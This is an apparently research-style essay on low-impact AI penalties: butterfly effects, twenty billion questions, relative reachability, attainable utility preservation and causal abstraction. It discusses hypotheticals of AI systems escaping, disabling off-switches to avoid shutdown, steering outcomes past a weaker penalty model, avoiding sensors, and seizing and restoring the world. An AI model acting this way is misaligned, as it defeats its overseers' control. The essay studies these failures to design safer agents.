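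Let A be 1 if the storm hits a given stretch with the vent open and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same with the vent shut. The inequality |E[A] − E[B]| ≤ E|A − B| always holds, where E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. The difference between the probabilities is therefore never larger than the expected difference between the histories, and it leaves out any influence the agent has but cannot predict.

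### A hurricane with many causes

Yudkowsky tested the reply with a story about an Oracle AI, one that only answers questions. Someone asks it whether a computer program halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

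Christiano replied that the AI would be in no position to realise it. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, so that it happens if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event alone always creates or prevents the hurricane, but the AI has to know about all the others to know which.

Suppose the hurricane depends on the sneeze and n other events. The AI has a best guess about each of the n, and each guess has an independent probability p of being wrong. An even number of wrong guesses leaves its forecast right, and an odd number makes it wrong. The probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number is

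((1 − p) − p)ⁿ = (1 − 2p)ⁿ,

because multiplying out the left side gives a minus sign to every combination with an odd number of errors. A sneeze swaps the two outcomes, so this is also the amount by which it shifts the probability of a hurricane.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the shift is about 0.13, so the hurricane has a probability of 57 per cent without the sneeze and 43 per cent with it, or the other way round. The shift falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ with n = 1,000, and to less than 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ with Christiano's million events. When p is small, the shift is roughly e^(−2np), where np is the AI's expected number of wrong guesses. Once np reaches ten or so, the sneeze has almost no predictable effect, even if the AI is right about 99 per cent of the events.

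The commenter wedrifid objected that the sneeze is informative even if the AI's information is far from perfect, as long as it has some information about every other event. This is correct, because the shift is exactly zero only if some guess is no better than a coin flip. But as Christiano answered, the difference between zero and 2^(−billion) doesn't affect a penalty unless the penalty treats zero specially.

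Unlike an XOR, a real hurricane depends on sea temperature and season, so an agent that warmed an ocean would shift the hurricane's probability predictably. Christiano needed only the weaker assumption that the outcome is sufficiently sensitive to many inputs. That assumption covers sneezes and vents but rightly excludes heating an ocean.

Christiano's argument also needs a source of uncertainty, even if physics is deterministic and the AI has all the data. For that case he relied on limited computing power and Yao's XOR lemma. *Revisiting the XOR lemma* (Viola, 2026) states that if circuits of a given size can predict a function only with correlation ε, then circuits of nearly that size can predict the XOR of k independent copies only with correlation of about εᵏ. Being right 99 per cent of the time is a correlation of 0.98, so 100 copies again give 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. However, nobody has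 shown that weather is made of independent hard functions, and the guarantee does not hold for an agent with far more computing power than the lemma assumes.

Wedrifid's deeper objection was that the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects someone's ignorance. By the laws of physics, the world with the sneeze has no hurricane and the world without it does. The reply still holds if this is true, because the boundary is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent can choose only on the basis of what it can work out. But accepting the reply does mean giving up the claim that a low-impact agent leaves the world as it was.

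### One predictable chain

Yudkowsky and wedrifid then argued that a single foreseeable butterfly effect is enough to cause trouble. In wedrifid's version, the program was built so that its halting proves a theorem. The researchers don't yet know that the theorem leads to new applied physics, which makes a new energy technology possible, which leads to one of several very different futures. The AI foresees all this, and also that refusing to answer would show the researchers how important the question is. So it has no harmless option.

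The XOR formula explains why influence stays predictable along this chain but not along the one leading to the hurricane. Suppose the chain has five links, and each event has a probability of 0.95 if the one before it happened and 0.05 if not. Each link preserves 90% of the difference in probability, so the answer shifts the probability of the last event by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Predictability depends on how much uncertainty lies between cause and effect, so a tiny cause can have a very predictable effect.

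A later comment in the same thread proposes a solution. The baseline is a world in which a random event replaced the AI's answer with a blank. If people destroy every trace of the AI's reasoning, they can't tell a deliberate blank from a random one, so a blank answer leads to the baseline itself and incurs no penalty. This gives the AI a safe option, but it will choose it whenever its answer matters. Armstrong accepted this drawback in an example of his own, in which one of the measurements is the Dow Jones index. The AI can predict the index both with and without its own output, because a safe-AI company is about to go public and publish its first test results. The AI then detects a large deviation and outputs nothing.

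In his breakup version, Yudkowsky imagines that an AI's answer predictably leads a researcher to leave their partner, and the AI then goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. The penalty measures the impact correctly here, but the AI expects a smaller penalty if it cancels an effect than if it lets the effect stand. Christiano fell back on a sealed box with one register, which people read only after the period the penalty covers. Yudkowsky replied that the safety of this arrangement did not come from an impact measure.

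### The same problem in ethics

Moral philosophers call a version of this objection cluelessness. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act may have consequences on this scale by changing who meets whom and which children are born. Lenman argues that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's consequences, so consequentialism gives us almost no guidance.

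A natural reply is that the unforeseeable consequences cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad. Lenman rejected this reply, partly because it relies on a disputed principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. Hilary Greaves defends a limited use of that principle in *Cluelessness* (2016). For any story in which helping an elderly person across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions and no clear way of weighing them. Her example is charity that saves lives and so also affects the size of the population, for better or worse.

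The vent and the storm are a case of simple cluelessness, where Greaves's symmetry makes P1 and P0 equal. Wedrifid's energy technology is closer to complex cluelessness. Suppose the AI can only estimate that the probability of war is between 0.2 and 0.6 if it answers and between 0.3 and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the two probabilities can vary separately, |P1 − P0| may be anything from 0 to 0.3. The AI will rarely answer if its designer uses 0.3, and will ignore a possible war if its designer uses 0.

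The analogy is limited because an impact penalty counts the size of a change but not its sign. In ethics, equal chances of a great good and a great harm cancel out, but under the penalty, an act that raises both chances by 10 percentage points has an impact of at least 0.2. The penalty ignores only outcomes whose probability the act doesn't change.

### Victims nobody can name

Arbital also discusses whether a penalty on foreseeable impacts would let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Suppose the greenhouse agent uses a pesticide that seeps into the water of a town with 10,000 residents. About 100 of them die in an ordinary year, and the pesticide will kill 10 more, but nobody can foresee who they will be. Each resident's chance of dying that year rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A rule that ignores changes of less than one percentage point would not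 penalize this increase for any resident.

The obvious repair is to count total deaths, which the agent expects the pesticide to raise from 100 to 110 in the town. Whether this works depends on how the penalty compares the totals. Deaths in the town vary by about 10 from year to year, so the distance between the distributions with and without the pesticide is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the variable is instead deaths in a country of 60 million, about 600,000 a year with random variation of about 775, the distance falls to 0.005, and the ten extra deaths barely affect the penalty. Comparing expected totals avoids this problem, because the difference is 10 in both cases.

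However, an agent can keep an expected total unchanged by offsetting one effect with another. Arbital mentions an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate constant. Similarly, the greenhouse agent might poison ten people and prevent ten road deaths. Adding up the absolute change in each person's risk would detect this if the poison and the safer roads affect different people, since it gives 10 for each group. If they affect the same people equally, nobody's risk changes, and no comparison of deaths can detect the poisoning. The penalty would need another variable, such as the concentration of pesticide in the water.

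So counting totals answers much of the worry about poison, but only for harms that somebody thought to include. The hurricane reply works without such a list, because it holds for any outcome whose probability the sneeze doesn't change.

### Agents that can forecast or steer

Because predictable influence depends on what the agent knows, an agent that learns more can be penalized for an act that previously counted as harmless. In the example of the hurricane with 1,000 other causes, a sneeze shifted the probability by 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. If the agent's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the shift becomes 0.82, and the penalty for the same sneeze rises from almost zero to nearly the maximum. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect incentives for inaction to grow as an agent gets better at predicting. They don't recommend limiting that ability, since an agent needs it to avoid side effects.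 Using coarser variables doesn't fully solve the problem, because chaos eventually changes those too, such as whether it rains.

Physics makes this kind of knowledge very hard to get for the weather. Forecast errors double every 2.5 days, so halving the initial error adds only 2.5 days to a forecast. To predict the vent's effect on the weather 82 days ahead, the agent would need to know the motion of the rest of the atmosphere to within billionths of a metre per second, which is about the size of the vent's disturbance. Lorenz's calculation for many scales of motion suggests that even this precision would not be enough. Christiano called near-perfect knowledge of nearly all the inputs an outlandish scenario for any realistic chaotic system, and that seems right for the weather.

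Steering a chaotic system takes much less knowledge than forecasting it far ahead, because a controller can measure again after each nudge. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes an experiment by Miyoshi and Sun on Lorenz's best-known model, a simple system whose path flips erratically between two wings. Every eight steps, they checked three simulations of its future path. If any showed a flip, they applied tiny perturbations to counteract it. The system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80 per cent of the time.

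The atmosphere is far harder to control, and ThatsMaths considers deflecting hurricanes a distant prospect. But researchers have started looking for where to intervene. One team studied Dolphin, a severe tropical storm off Japan in 2020, and identified the times and locations at which tiny fluctuations were most likely to change its path, according to a news report from the American Institute of Physics.

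An agent that could do this deliberately would receive a large penalty, as in the coastal example, provided the penalty uses forecasts as good as the ones the agent plans with. If a weaker model computes the penalty, it can't distinguish the steering nudges from any other stirred air, so the agent isn't penalized for them. In the 2019 discussion, one contributor worries that leaving butterfly effects unpenalized would give an agent a reason to cause them on purpose. The easiest fix they see is to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would obviously make it less useful. They also note that an agent that can't perceive air molecules will rightly ignore their positions, but one with only human senses might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room.

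A weakness of using one model for both jobs is that an agent penalised only for effects it can foresee may prefer not to learn about them. If the greenhouse agent would learn from the groundwater sensor that its fertiliser is reaching the neighbour's well, it scores better by never reading the sensor.

### Averaging over outside disturbances

Lindner and colleagues suggest a version that depends less on what the agent knows. Passing cars and birds also create small disturbances in the air, so they propose averaging over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. They would then compare p(s | A), the probability of a state s given the agent's actions A, with p(s | B), its probability given the baseline actions B. They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with the argument that probabilities suit this purpose better than single counterfactual histories. As of 2021, they knew of no working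 impact penalty built this way.

The averaging keeps the penalty from saturating even for an agent that could predict the disturbances, but it can also hide deliberate steering. Suppose a hurricane happens if an odd number of certain events happen. Opening the vent is one of these events, and each of the others is a fair coin flip that the agent can observe. The agent opens the vent exactly when an even number of the others happen, so the hurricane always happens. Averaged over the coin flips, the probability of a hurricane is one half whether the vent is open or shut, so comparing the two actions gives an impact of zero.

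Comparing policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions, does reveal the steering. The probability of a hurricane is 1 under this agent's policy and one half under a policy of leaving the vent shut. The average therefore has to cover both the disturbances and the agent's responses to them, and computing it requires knowing what the agent can observe.

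## Choosing the variables that count as outside

Comparing probabilities deals with the butterfly effect, but the agent still needs to know which probabilities to compare. If it compares only the reservoir and the neighbour's field, it may ruin anything the greenhouse manager forgot to list. If it compares complete descriptions of the world, every plan again has the maximum impact. As a middle option, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by a huge number of varied measurements, chosen so that an AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them.

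### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein call this approach "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These variables needn't matter in themselves to work as tripwires, since an AI that takes over needs energy, materials and money, and getting them would probably change some of the values. To constrain a superintelligent AI, Armstrong and Levinstein would want millions or billions of variables.

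Each possible world w has a vector V_w, which lists the values of all the variables in that world, with continuous ones sorted into bins. Worlds with the same vector form one cell of the coarse-graining. If X is the event that the AI comes on, the penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

Armstrong's earlier version added up the differences between the two probabilities over all the cells, whereas R is the largest single difference.

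Nobody has to measure the variables, because they only define the cells and the agent supplies the estimates. The definitions can also be rough. For example, the closing number on the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on one particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the agent would still be comparing worlds where the signal is the same.

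The list has to exclude any variable that is too closely tied to X. If it included the greenhouse controller's own electricity use, which is zero when the controller is off, no cell would be possible both with the controller on and with it off. Even a controller that did nothing would then count as having an impact. The list can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. Armstrong and Levinstein deal separately with effects that people want, for example by excluding the content of the AI's message from R.

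Armstrong and Levinstein also explain why they can't use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. The outcome "the AI stayed off" has probability 1 given ¬X and 0 given X, so the divergence of the world without the AI from the world with it is infinite whatever the AI does. Leaving X out of the cells removes this infinity, but the divergence becomes infinite again if the AI makes any previously possible cell impossible. They mention bounded Bregman divergences as alternatives but leave open whether these would work.

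### Twenty coin flips

Armstrong and Levinstein don't give a numerical example of their formula. The toy calculation below, which is not from their paper, shows that R responds far more to some kinds of impact than to others.

Suppose there are 20 variables and, without the AI, each is an independent fair coin flip. There are 2²⁰ cells, a little over a million, each with a probability of about one in a million. Now the AI fixes one variable, say by making sure the power company cuts off the hospital. Half the cells become impossible and the other half become twice as probable. Each cell's probability changes by 2⁻²⁰, so R is about 10⁻⁶.

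If the AI instead influences all 20 variables so that each takes the AI's preferred value 90 per cent of the time, the cell in which all 20 take their preferred values has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. R is then also about 0.12, more than 100,000 times as large.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event that the variables can describe. The table compares it with R and with the largest change in the probability of a single variable.

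| What the AI does | R | Total variation distance | Largest change in one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 1 of 20 fair variables | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Biases all 20 to 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Reverses a 21st variable that was certain | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves a billion fair variables from 0.5 to 0.5001 | almost 0 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |

In the third row, the extra variable might be whether the town has any living residents. If the AI kills them all and the 20 coin flips continue as before, every cell that was possible becomes impossible. The total variation distance is then at its maximum, but R is only one in a million because no cell has a higher probability than that before or after the killings.

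So R mostly measures how concentrated the future is. That suits the disaster Armstrong and Levinstein worry about most, an AI that optimises the whole world for its goal, but not the greenhouse manager's worry about one flooded field. It also defeats one purpose of grouping worlds into cells, which was to raise the alarm when a single variable deviates, even if all the others look normal.

Adding variables makes this worse. Each additional fair coin flip halves the R of a single decisive change. With a billion variables, an AI that controls each one 99 per cent of the time has an R of about 10 to the power of minus 4.4 million.

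Armstrong and Levinstein could answer that the other variables would not carry on as before. If everyone in the town died, its traffic, sewage and power demand would fall to predictable levels, one cell would become very probable, and R would be large. This is a good answer for a catastrophe that makes the variables predictable, but it doesn't work for a smaller harm, such as poisoning ten residents, that leaves them as noisy as before.

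Total variation distance has the opposite fault. If n independent, fair binary variables each shift in probability by a small amount ε, the distance is approximately 2Φ(ε√n) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a billion variables and a shift of 0.0001, ε√n is 3.16 and the distance is 0.998. Nobody could detect the shift in any one variable, but someone who observed all of them could tell almost with certainty whether the AI was on. Because the distance cannot exceed 1, an agent with many tiny, predictable effects would get nearly the same penalty for heating a greenhouse as for conquering a country.

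The last column doesn't depend on the number of variables, and it is large for the dead town. However, it leaves out changes in how variables are related. Suppose two hospitals each independently have an even chance of a power cut in a given year, and the AI arranges for the cuts to happen together. Neither hospital's own probability changes, but a year in which both lose power becomes twice as likely. To capture this, the designer would need to add a variable for "both hospitals without power", and one for every other combination that matters.

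Naiff and Goel restate the idea for an agent that moves step by step through states, each with a list of features. Their example of a penalty is the expected largest difference between the features of the actual state and those of a baseline state, which may be random. If the features are 20 coin flips, a randomly drawn baseline differs from the actual state in at least one feature with probability 1 − 2⁻²⁰, even if the agent does nothing. This brings back the saturation that comes from comparing histories, so the agent has to average the features before subtracting them.

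### The price of impact

The factor μ needed in U = u − μR also depends on the size of R. In the greenhouse example, doing nothing scored 0.40 on the task, ordinary heating 0.95, and heating combined with a scheme against other electricity customers 1.00. Suppose ordinary heating moves each of 20 fair variables from 0.5 to 0.51, and the scheme also fixes one of them with certainty. R is then 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary heating and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ for heating with the scheme, so ordinary heating is the best plan for any μ between about 37,000 and 1.2 million.

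Now the designer tries to make the agent safer by adding ten more fair variables that neither plan affects. Every R falls by a factor of 1,024, so the safe range for μ rises to between 38 million and 1.2 billion. If the designer keeps μ at one million, the longer list causes the agent to scheme.

A designer who lowers μ from a very large value can also easily miss the safe range, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned. Lindner and colleagues add that fixed-size steps, like other common tuning procedures, may always skip it.

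Reducing μ by a fixed proportion at each step would help in the greenhouse. The top of the safe range is 32 times the bottom, so a designer who halves μ each time must land inside it. But halving works only if a safe range exists and its top is at least twice its bottom, which the designer can't know in advance. Naiff and Goel also point out that the designer may not notice having left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't. A plan that looks harmless in a test is then weak evidence that μ is high enough.

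Lindner and colleagues also describe the factor as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an agent penalized for impact behaves like one with a fixed limit on it. A manager might find it easier to choose a limit than a weight, but she would still need to know what a given amount of R means in the greenhouse, and that depends on the list.

### Putting things back

The agent can also restore each variable on the list to its baseline value. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and kills people to keep the death rate constant. Whether the killing benefits the AI depends on what else is on the list.

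Suppose 100 residents of a town die each year, 25 of them from cancer, and the penalty adds up the absolute changes in the listed variables. If the list contains total deaths and cancer deaths, a cure changes each by 25, for a penalty of 50. If the AI then poisons 25 people, total deaths return to 100 and the penalty falls to 25. Adding deaths by poison to the list raises the penalty for this plan to 50, the same as for the cure alone. Adding another variable that changes with the poisoning but not the cure would give the cure alone the lower penalty. Adding instead a variable that the cure changes and the poisoning returns to normal, such as the number of funerals, would favour the killing again. So a long list helps only if the harm moves more of its variables away from normal than it returns to normal.

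Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Opening the door is only a means to the task, whereas the lower death rate in the cancer example is a consequence of the task and the reason somebody wanted it done. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting. It penalizes the agent for breaking the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door.

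Lindner and colleagues propose separating the two kinds with a causal graph. The agent may undo any of its effects except those that follow from the goal state. In the greenhouse, the goal state is warm air. Live seedlings and the sale of crops follow from it, so the agent must not undo them. The heater's 30 kilowatts of extra demand follow from the heating, not from the warmth, so the agent may offset them by turning off a lamp. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open question how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state.

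Naiff and Goel describe another penalty, which Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and others proposed in 2022. The penalty at each step is γd′ − d, where d is the current distance from the baseline, d′ is the distance after the step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and only the final distance matters. The agent is therefore not penalized for opening a door and closing it again, or for seizing the world and restoring it before the end. Armstrong wanted to prevent such a takeover by penalizing the largest deviation at any time, but that also penalizes temporary changes the manager wants to permit, such as opening the door.

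### What people care about

Armstrong makes an argument, repeated by Naiff and Goel, that supports Arbital's claim that the choice of variables is value-laden. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

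Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a chemical plant's controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either stands idle or risks releasing poison. They add that penalising all change also discourages good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

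Arbital considers a rule that would separate wanted from unwanted consequences without referring to values. The agent could cause only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. If the task were to paint cars pink, the rule would permit people noticing the colour but not paint that replicates itself. The rule can fail when the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant. If most ways of shutting it down released some radioactivity, the rule would permit a typical release, whereas people want as little as possible.

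Naiff and Goel think that learning what counts as impact is still easier than learning what is good, because people agree about it more. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a large change. Where people disagree, one can count an act as impactful if it is impactful for anyone. This is the cautious choice, since overestimating impact only makes the agent less useful. A variable that nobody values can also stand in for ones that people do value. If the moon disappeared, for example, much else that matters would change too.

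These arguments support using tripwires to detect large disasters, since a takeover would disturb something on almost any varied list of variables. Armstrong admitted in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while economic output and the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute stayed about the same, but he argued that each added measurement makes this harder. Arbital's claim seems right for harm on the scale of a field or a poisoned well. Few variables register such harm, so someone has to deliberately include them and give them enough weight.

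An imperfect list may still be useful. Arbital suggests that the agent could sort the effects of its plan by size and ask its operators which of the largest are acceptable. The measure of size then only has to place serious effects near the top. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, which would replace the list with examples, though they expect that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

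### Measures without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein also tried to avoid choosing variables. One of their proposals is that an AI has little impact if nobody could later tell that it had been on. Similarly, if no record remains of whether a person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little effect on the world. In their proposal, an ideal observer examines random samples of all the data in a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years ahead, to judge whether the AI had been on. R is the smallest share of the data at which the observer could expect to favour one answer over the other by a factor of ten.

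As Armstrong and Levinstein write it, this R is small when the AI is easy to detect, so the agent's goal would have to include it with the opposite sign, or use one minus the share. They also concede that an observer with all the data might always detect the AI. And an AI can be easy to detect without doing much harm. One that carved its name into a thousand uninhabited rocks would be easier to detect than one that poisoned a single well.

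Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that serious side effects close off possibilities. Their measure uses the reachability of a state y from a state x, which I(x; y) will denote here. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with the baseline state s′:

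d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(I(s′; y) − I(s; y), 0).

The measure is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. States that have become easier to reach don't count. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with checking only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, which gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty. In one of their test worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either sideways or down into a corner, and it can't undo either push. Pushing the box sideways leaves most positions reachable, but a box in the corner can't be moved out. Only the relative measure gives the agent a reason to push it sideways.

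The measure also fixes the earlier problem of an agent that counts changed facts and so floods a field to avoid changing 200 cells of air. With γ at 1, warming the air adds no penalty, however many cells the model has, because the agent can let it cool again. Permanently ruining the field's soil is penalized because it makes many states unreachable.

However, the average depends only weakly on the amount of damage. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing can mend them. Together they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Breaking one vase makes half of these unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the eighth adds only 0.004, and the penalty for breaking all 100 is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred. This one does, but it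 gives an agent that has already broken several vases little reason to spare the rest.

### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which it doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible for that reward afterwards. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing,

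Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale.

Suppose the greenhouse agent's three auxiliary goals are a full reservoir, a dry field and a good melon crop. It could collect rewards of 10, 8 and 2 on these goals if it does nothing, and 7, 8 and 4 if it opens the irrigation main. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the default Turner and colleagues used, opening the main reduces the agent's reward by 0.17.

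The penalty applies to the better melon crop as well as the lower reservoir. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown without penalty. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, hiding from the operators increases what the agent could achieve on almost every goal.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests its method in five small grid worlds, where the agent has to reach a goal without, for example, wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. The auxiliary rewards, usually 30 of them, were drawn at random, so they contained no information about crates or people. Five were enough to produce careful behaviour in these worlds. The paper takes this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others.

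Dividing the penalty by the scale gives λ a natural unit, which μ lacks in the formula with cells. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, whatever the auxiliary rewards are. Small values of λ allow side effects again. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, a procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein distrust. In a world of a few squares, a designer can see all the side effects, so the procedure is much safer there than in larger worlds.

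The version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test, in which the operators would switch the agent off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is running and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although avoiding shutdown is worth about 250. To fix this, Turner and colleagues use a model to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each choice, so that the agent is still running if it disabled the switch and off if it did not.

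Lindner and colleagues object that simulations in which an agent stops acting make ordinary sequences of actions look dangerous, because an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation has it do nothing after take-off. They also report that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to more complex environments in 2020.

Krakovna and colleagues show that their measure and Turner's have the same form:

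d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x ranges over "sources of value", Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could do on x from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f determines whether gains count. In relative reachability the sources are states, and in attainable utility preservation they are reward functions. The designer no longer has to list variables but still has to choose the sources and their weights. For example, with one auxiliary goal for each vase, the penalty for breaking 100 vases is 100 times the penalty for breaking one. Lindner and colleagues conclude that specifying the value of side effects remains an open problem in this framework.

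### Impact on the world or on somebody in it

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) also argues against describing impact as a change in the state of the world. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. Losing one's sight, failing a crucial exam or taking a pill that makes murder seem acceptable matters a great deal, though it physically changes very little. He predicts that a 20,000-dollar bonus would feel just as important to us if we had no idea what anything was made of. He concludes that impact is a change in an agent's ability to get what it wants. The ontology then matters much less, as long as it can represent what the agent cares about.

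This account explains well why events feel important to people, but it may not free a penalty from the choice of variables, because an auxiliary reward has to reward something in the agent's model. A grid world contains little besides the agent and a crate or a person, so a random reward will almost always depend on them. In a greenhouse model with 200 cells of air and one variable for the neighbour's field, a random reward would mostly depend on the air. The success of random rewards in the grid worlds may therefore be partly due to what the designers chose to put in those worlds.

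TurnTrout's account also raises the question of whose abilities count. The penalty in attainable utility preservation uses the agent's own ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs, but this proxy can fail. If the greenhouse agent can pump out the neighbour's field at any time, flooding the field barely reduces what the agent could achieve, while the neighbour loses the harvest. Naiff and Goel raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage without losing any of its own options.

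## Causal abstraction: when coarse variables describe an action correctly

Every penalty discussed so far relies on the agent's forecast of how an action will change coarse variables, such as the level of the reservoir or whether the neighbour's field is wet. Predictions based on a coarse variable can be accurate for years and still be wrong about the effects of an action. They depend on how the variable usually comes to have its value, and an action may produce the same value in a different way.

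### Two kinds of cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses a simplified, invented example about heart disease to explain the problem. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. In the example, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and their levels are independent. 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL.

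| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient with high LDL and high HDL cholesterol wants to lower total cholesterol to medium. A drug that lowers LDL reduces the chance of heart disease from 0.3 to 0.1, but a drug that lowers HDL raises it to 0.8. So lowering total cholesterol has no single effect on the chance of heart disease.

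Total cholesterol is still useful for prediction. Of the people with a medium level, 32 in every 44 have it because of LDL and 12 because of HDL, so their chance of heart disease is (32 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.1)/44, or about 0.61. An insurer could rely on that figure as long as people's habits stayed the same, but a doctor who used it to predict the effect of either drug would be badly wrong.

Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of manipulation ambiguous. If we know only that somebody will set total cholesterol to medium, we can give the range of possible effects, put probabilities on the ways of doing it, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce one number, but would not show that it depends on how the researchers changed the level. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that diet experiments did conflict, with some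 finding that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease and others finding that it raised the risk.

In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on the total: 0.1 for low, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high. Setting the total to medium now gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease whether HDL is high or low. But it still has no single effect on another disease in the example, whose chance is 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. The same coarse variable can therefore be sound for predicting one effect of an action but not another.

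### Intervening and then coarsening

A structural causal model consists of the equations behind a causal graph, and an intervention replaces some of them with fixed values. The model's exogenous variables, such as rainfall, get their values from outside the model, and a context assigns a value to each of them. Rubenstein and colleagues add a set of allowed interventions, which are those the modeller can carry out or wants to reason about. In their example of a room with two light bulbs, somebody without access to the switch can remove a bulb but can't turn it on, so the only allowed interventions turn bulbs off.

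Now take a detailed model L and a coarse model H of the same system. A map τ turns each state of L into a state of H, and a map ω turns each allowed intervention on L into one on H. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_L given do(i)) = P_H given do(ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the resulting probabilities. On the right, we coarsen the intervention and then compute the result in the coarse model. The two results must be equal. In the first cholesterol example, both drugs correspond to "set the total to medium" but lead to different chances of heart disease, so no coarse model can match both.

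The map ω must also reach every intervention on H and preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another, the coarse counterpart of the first must extend that of the second. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without this requirement, the coarse model could describe an undisturbed system as one that somebody had intervened on.

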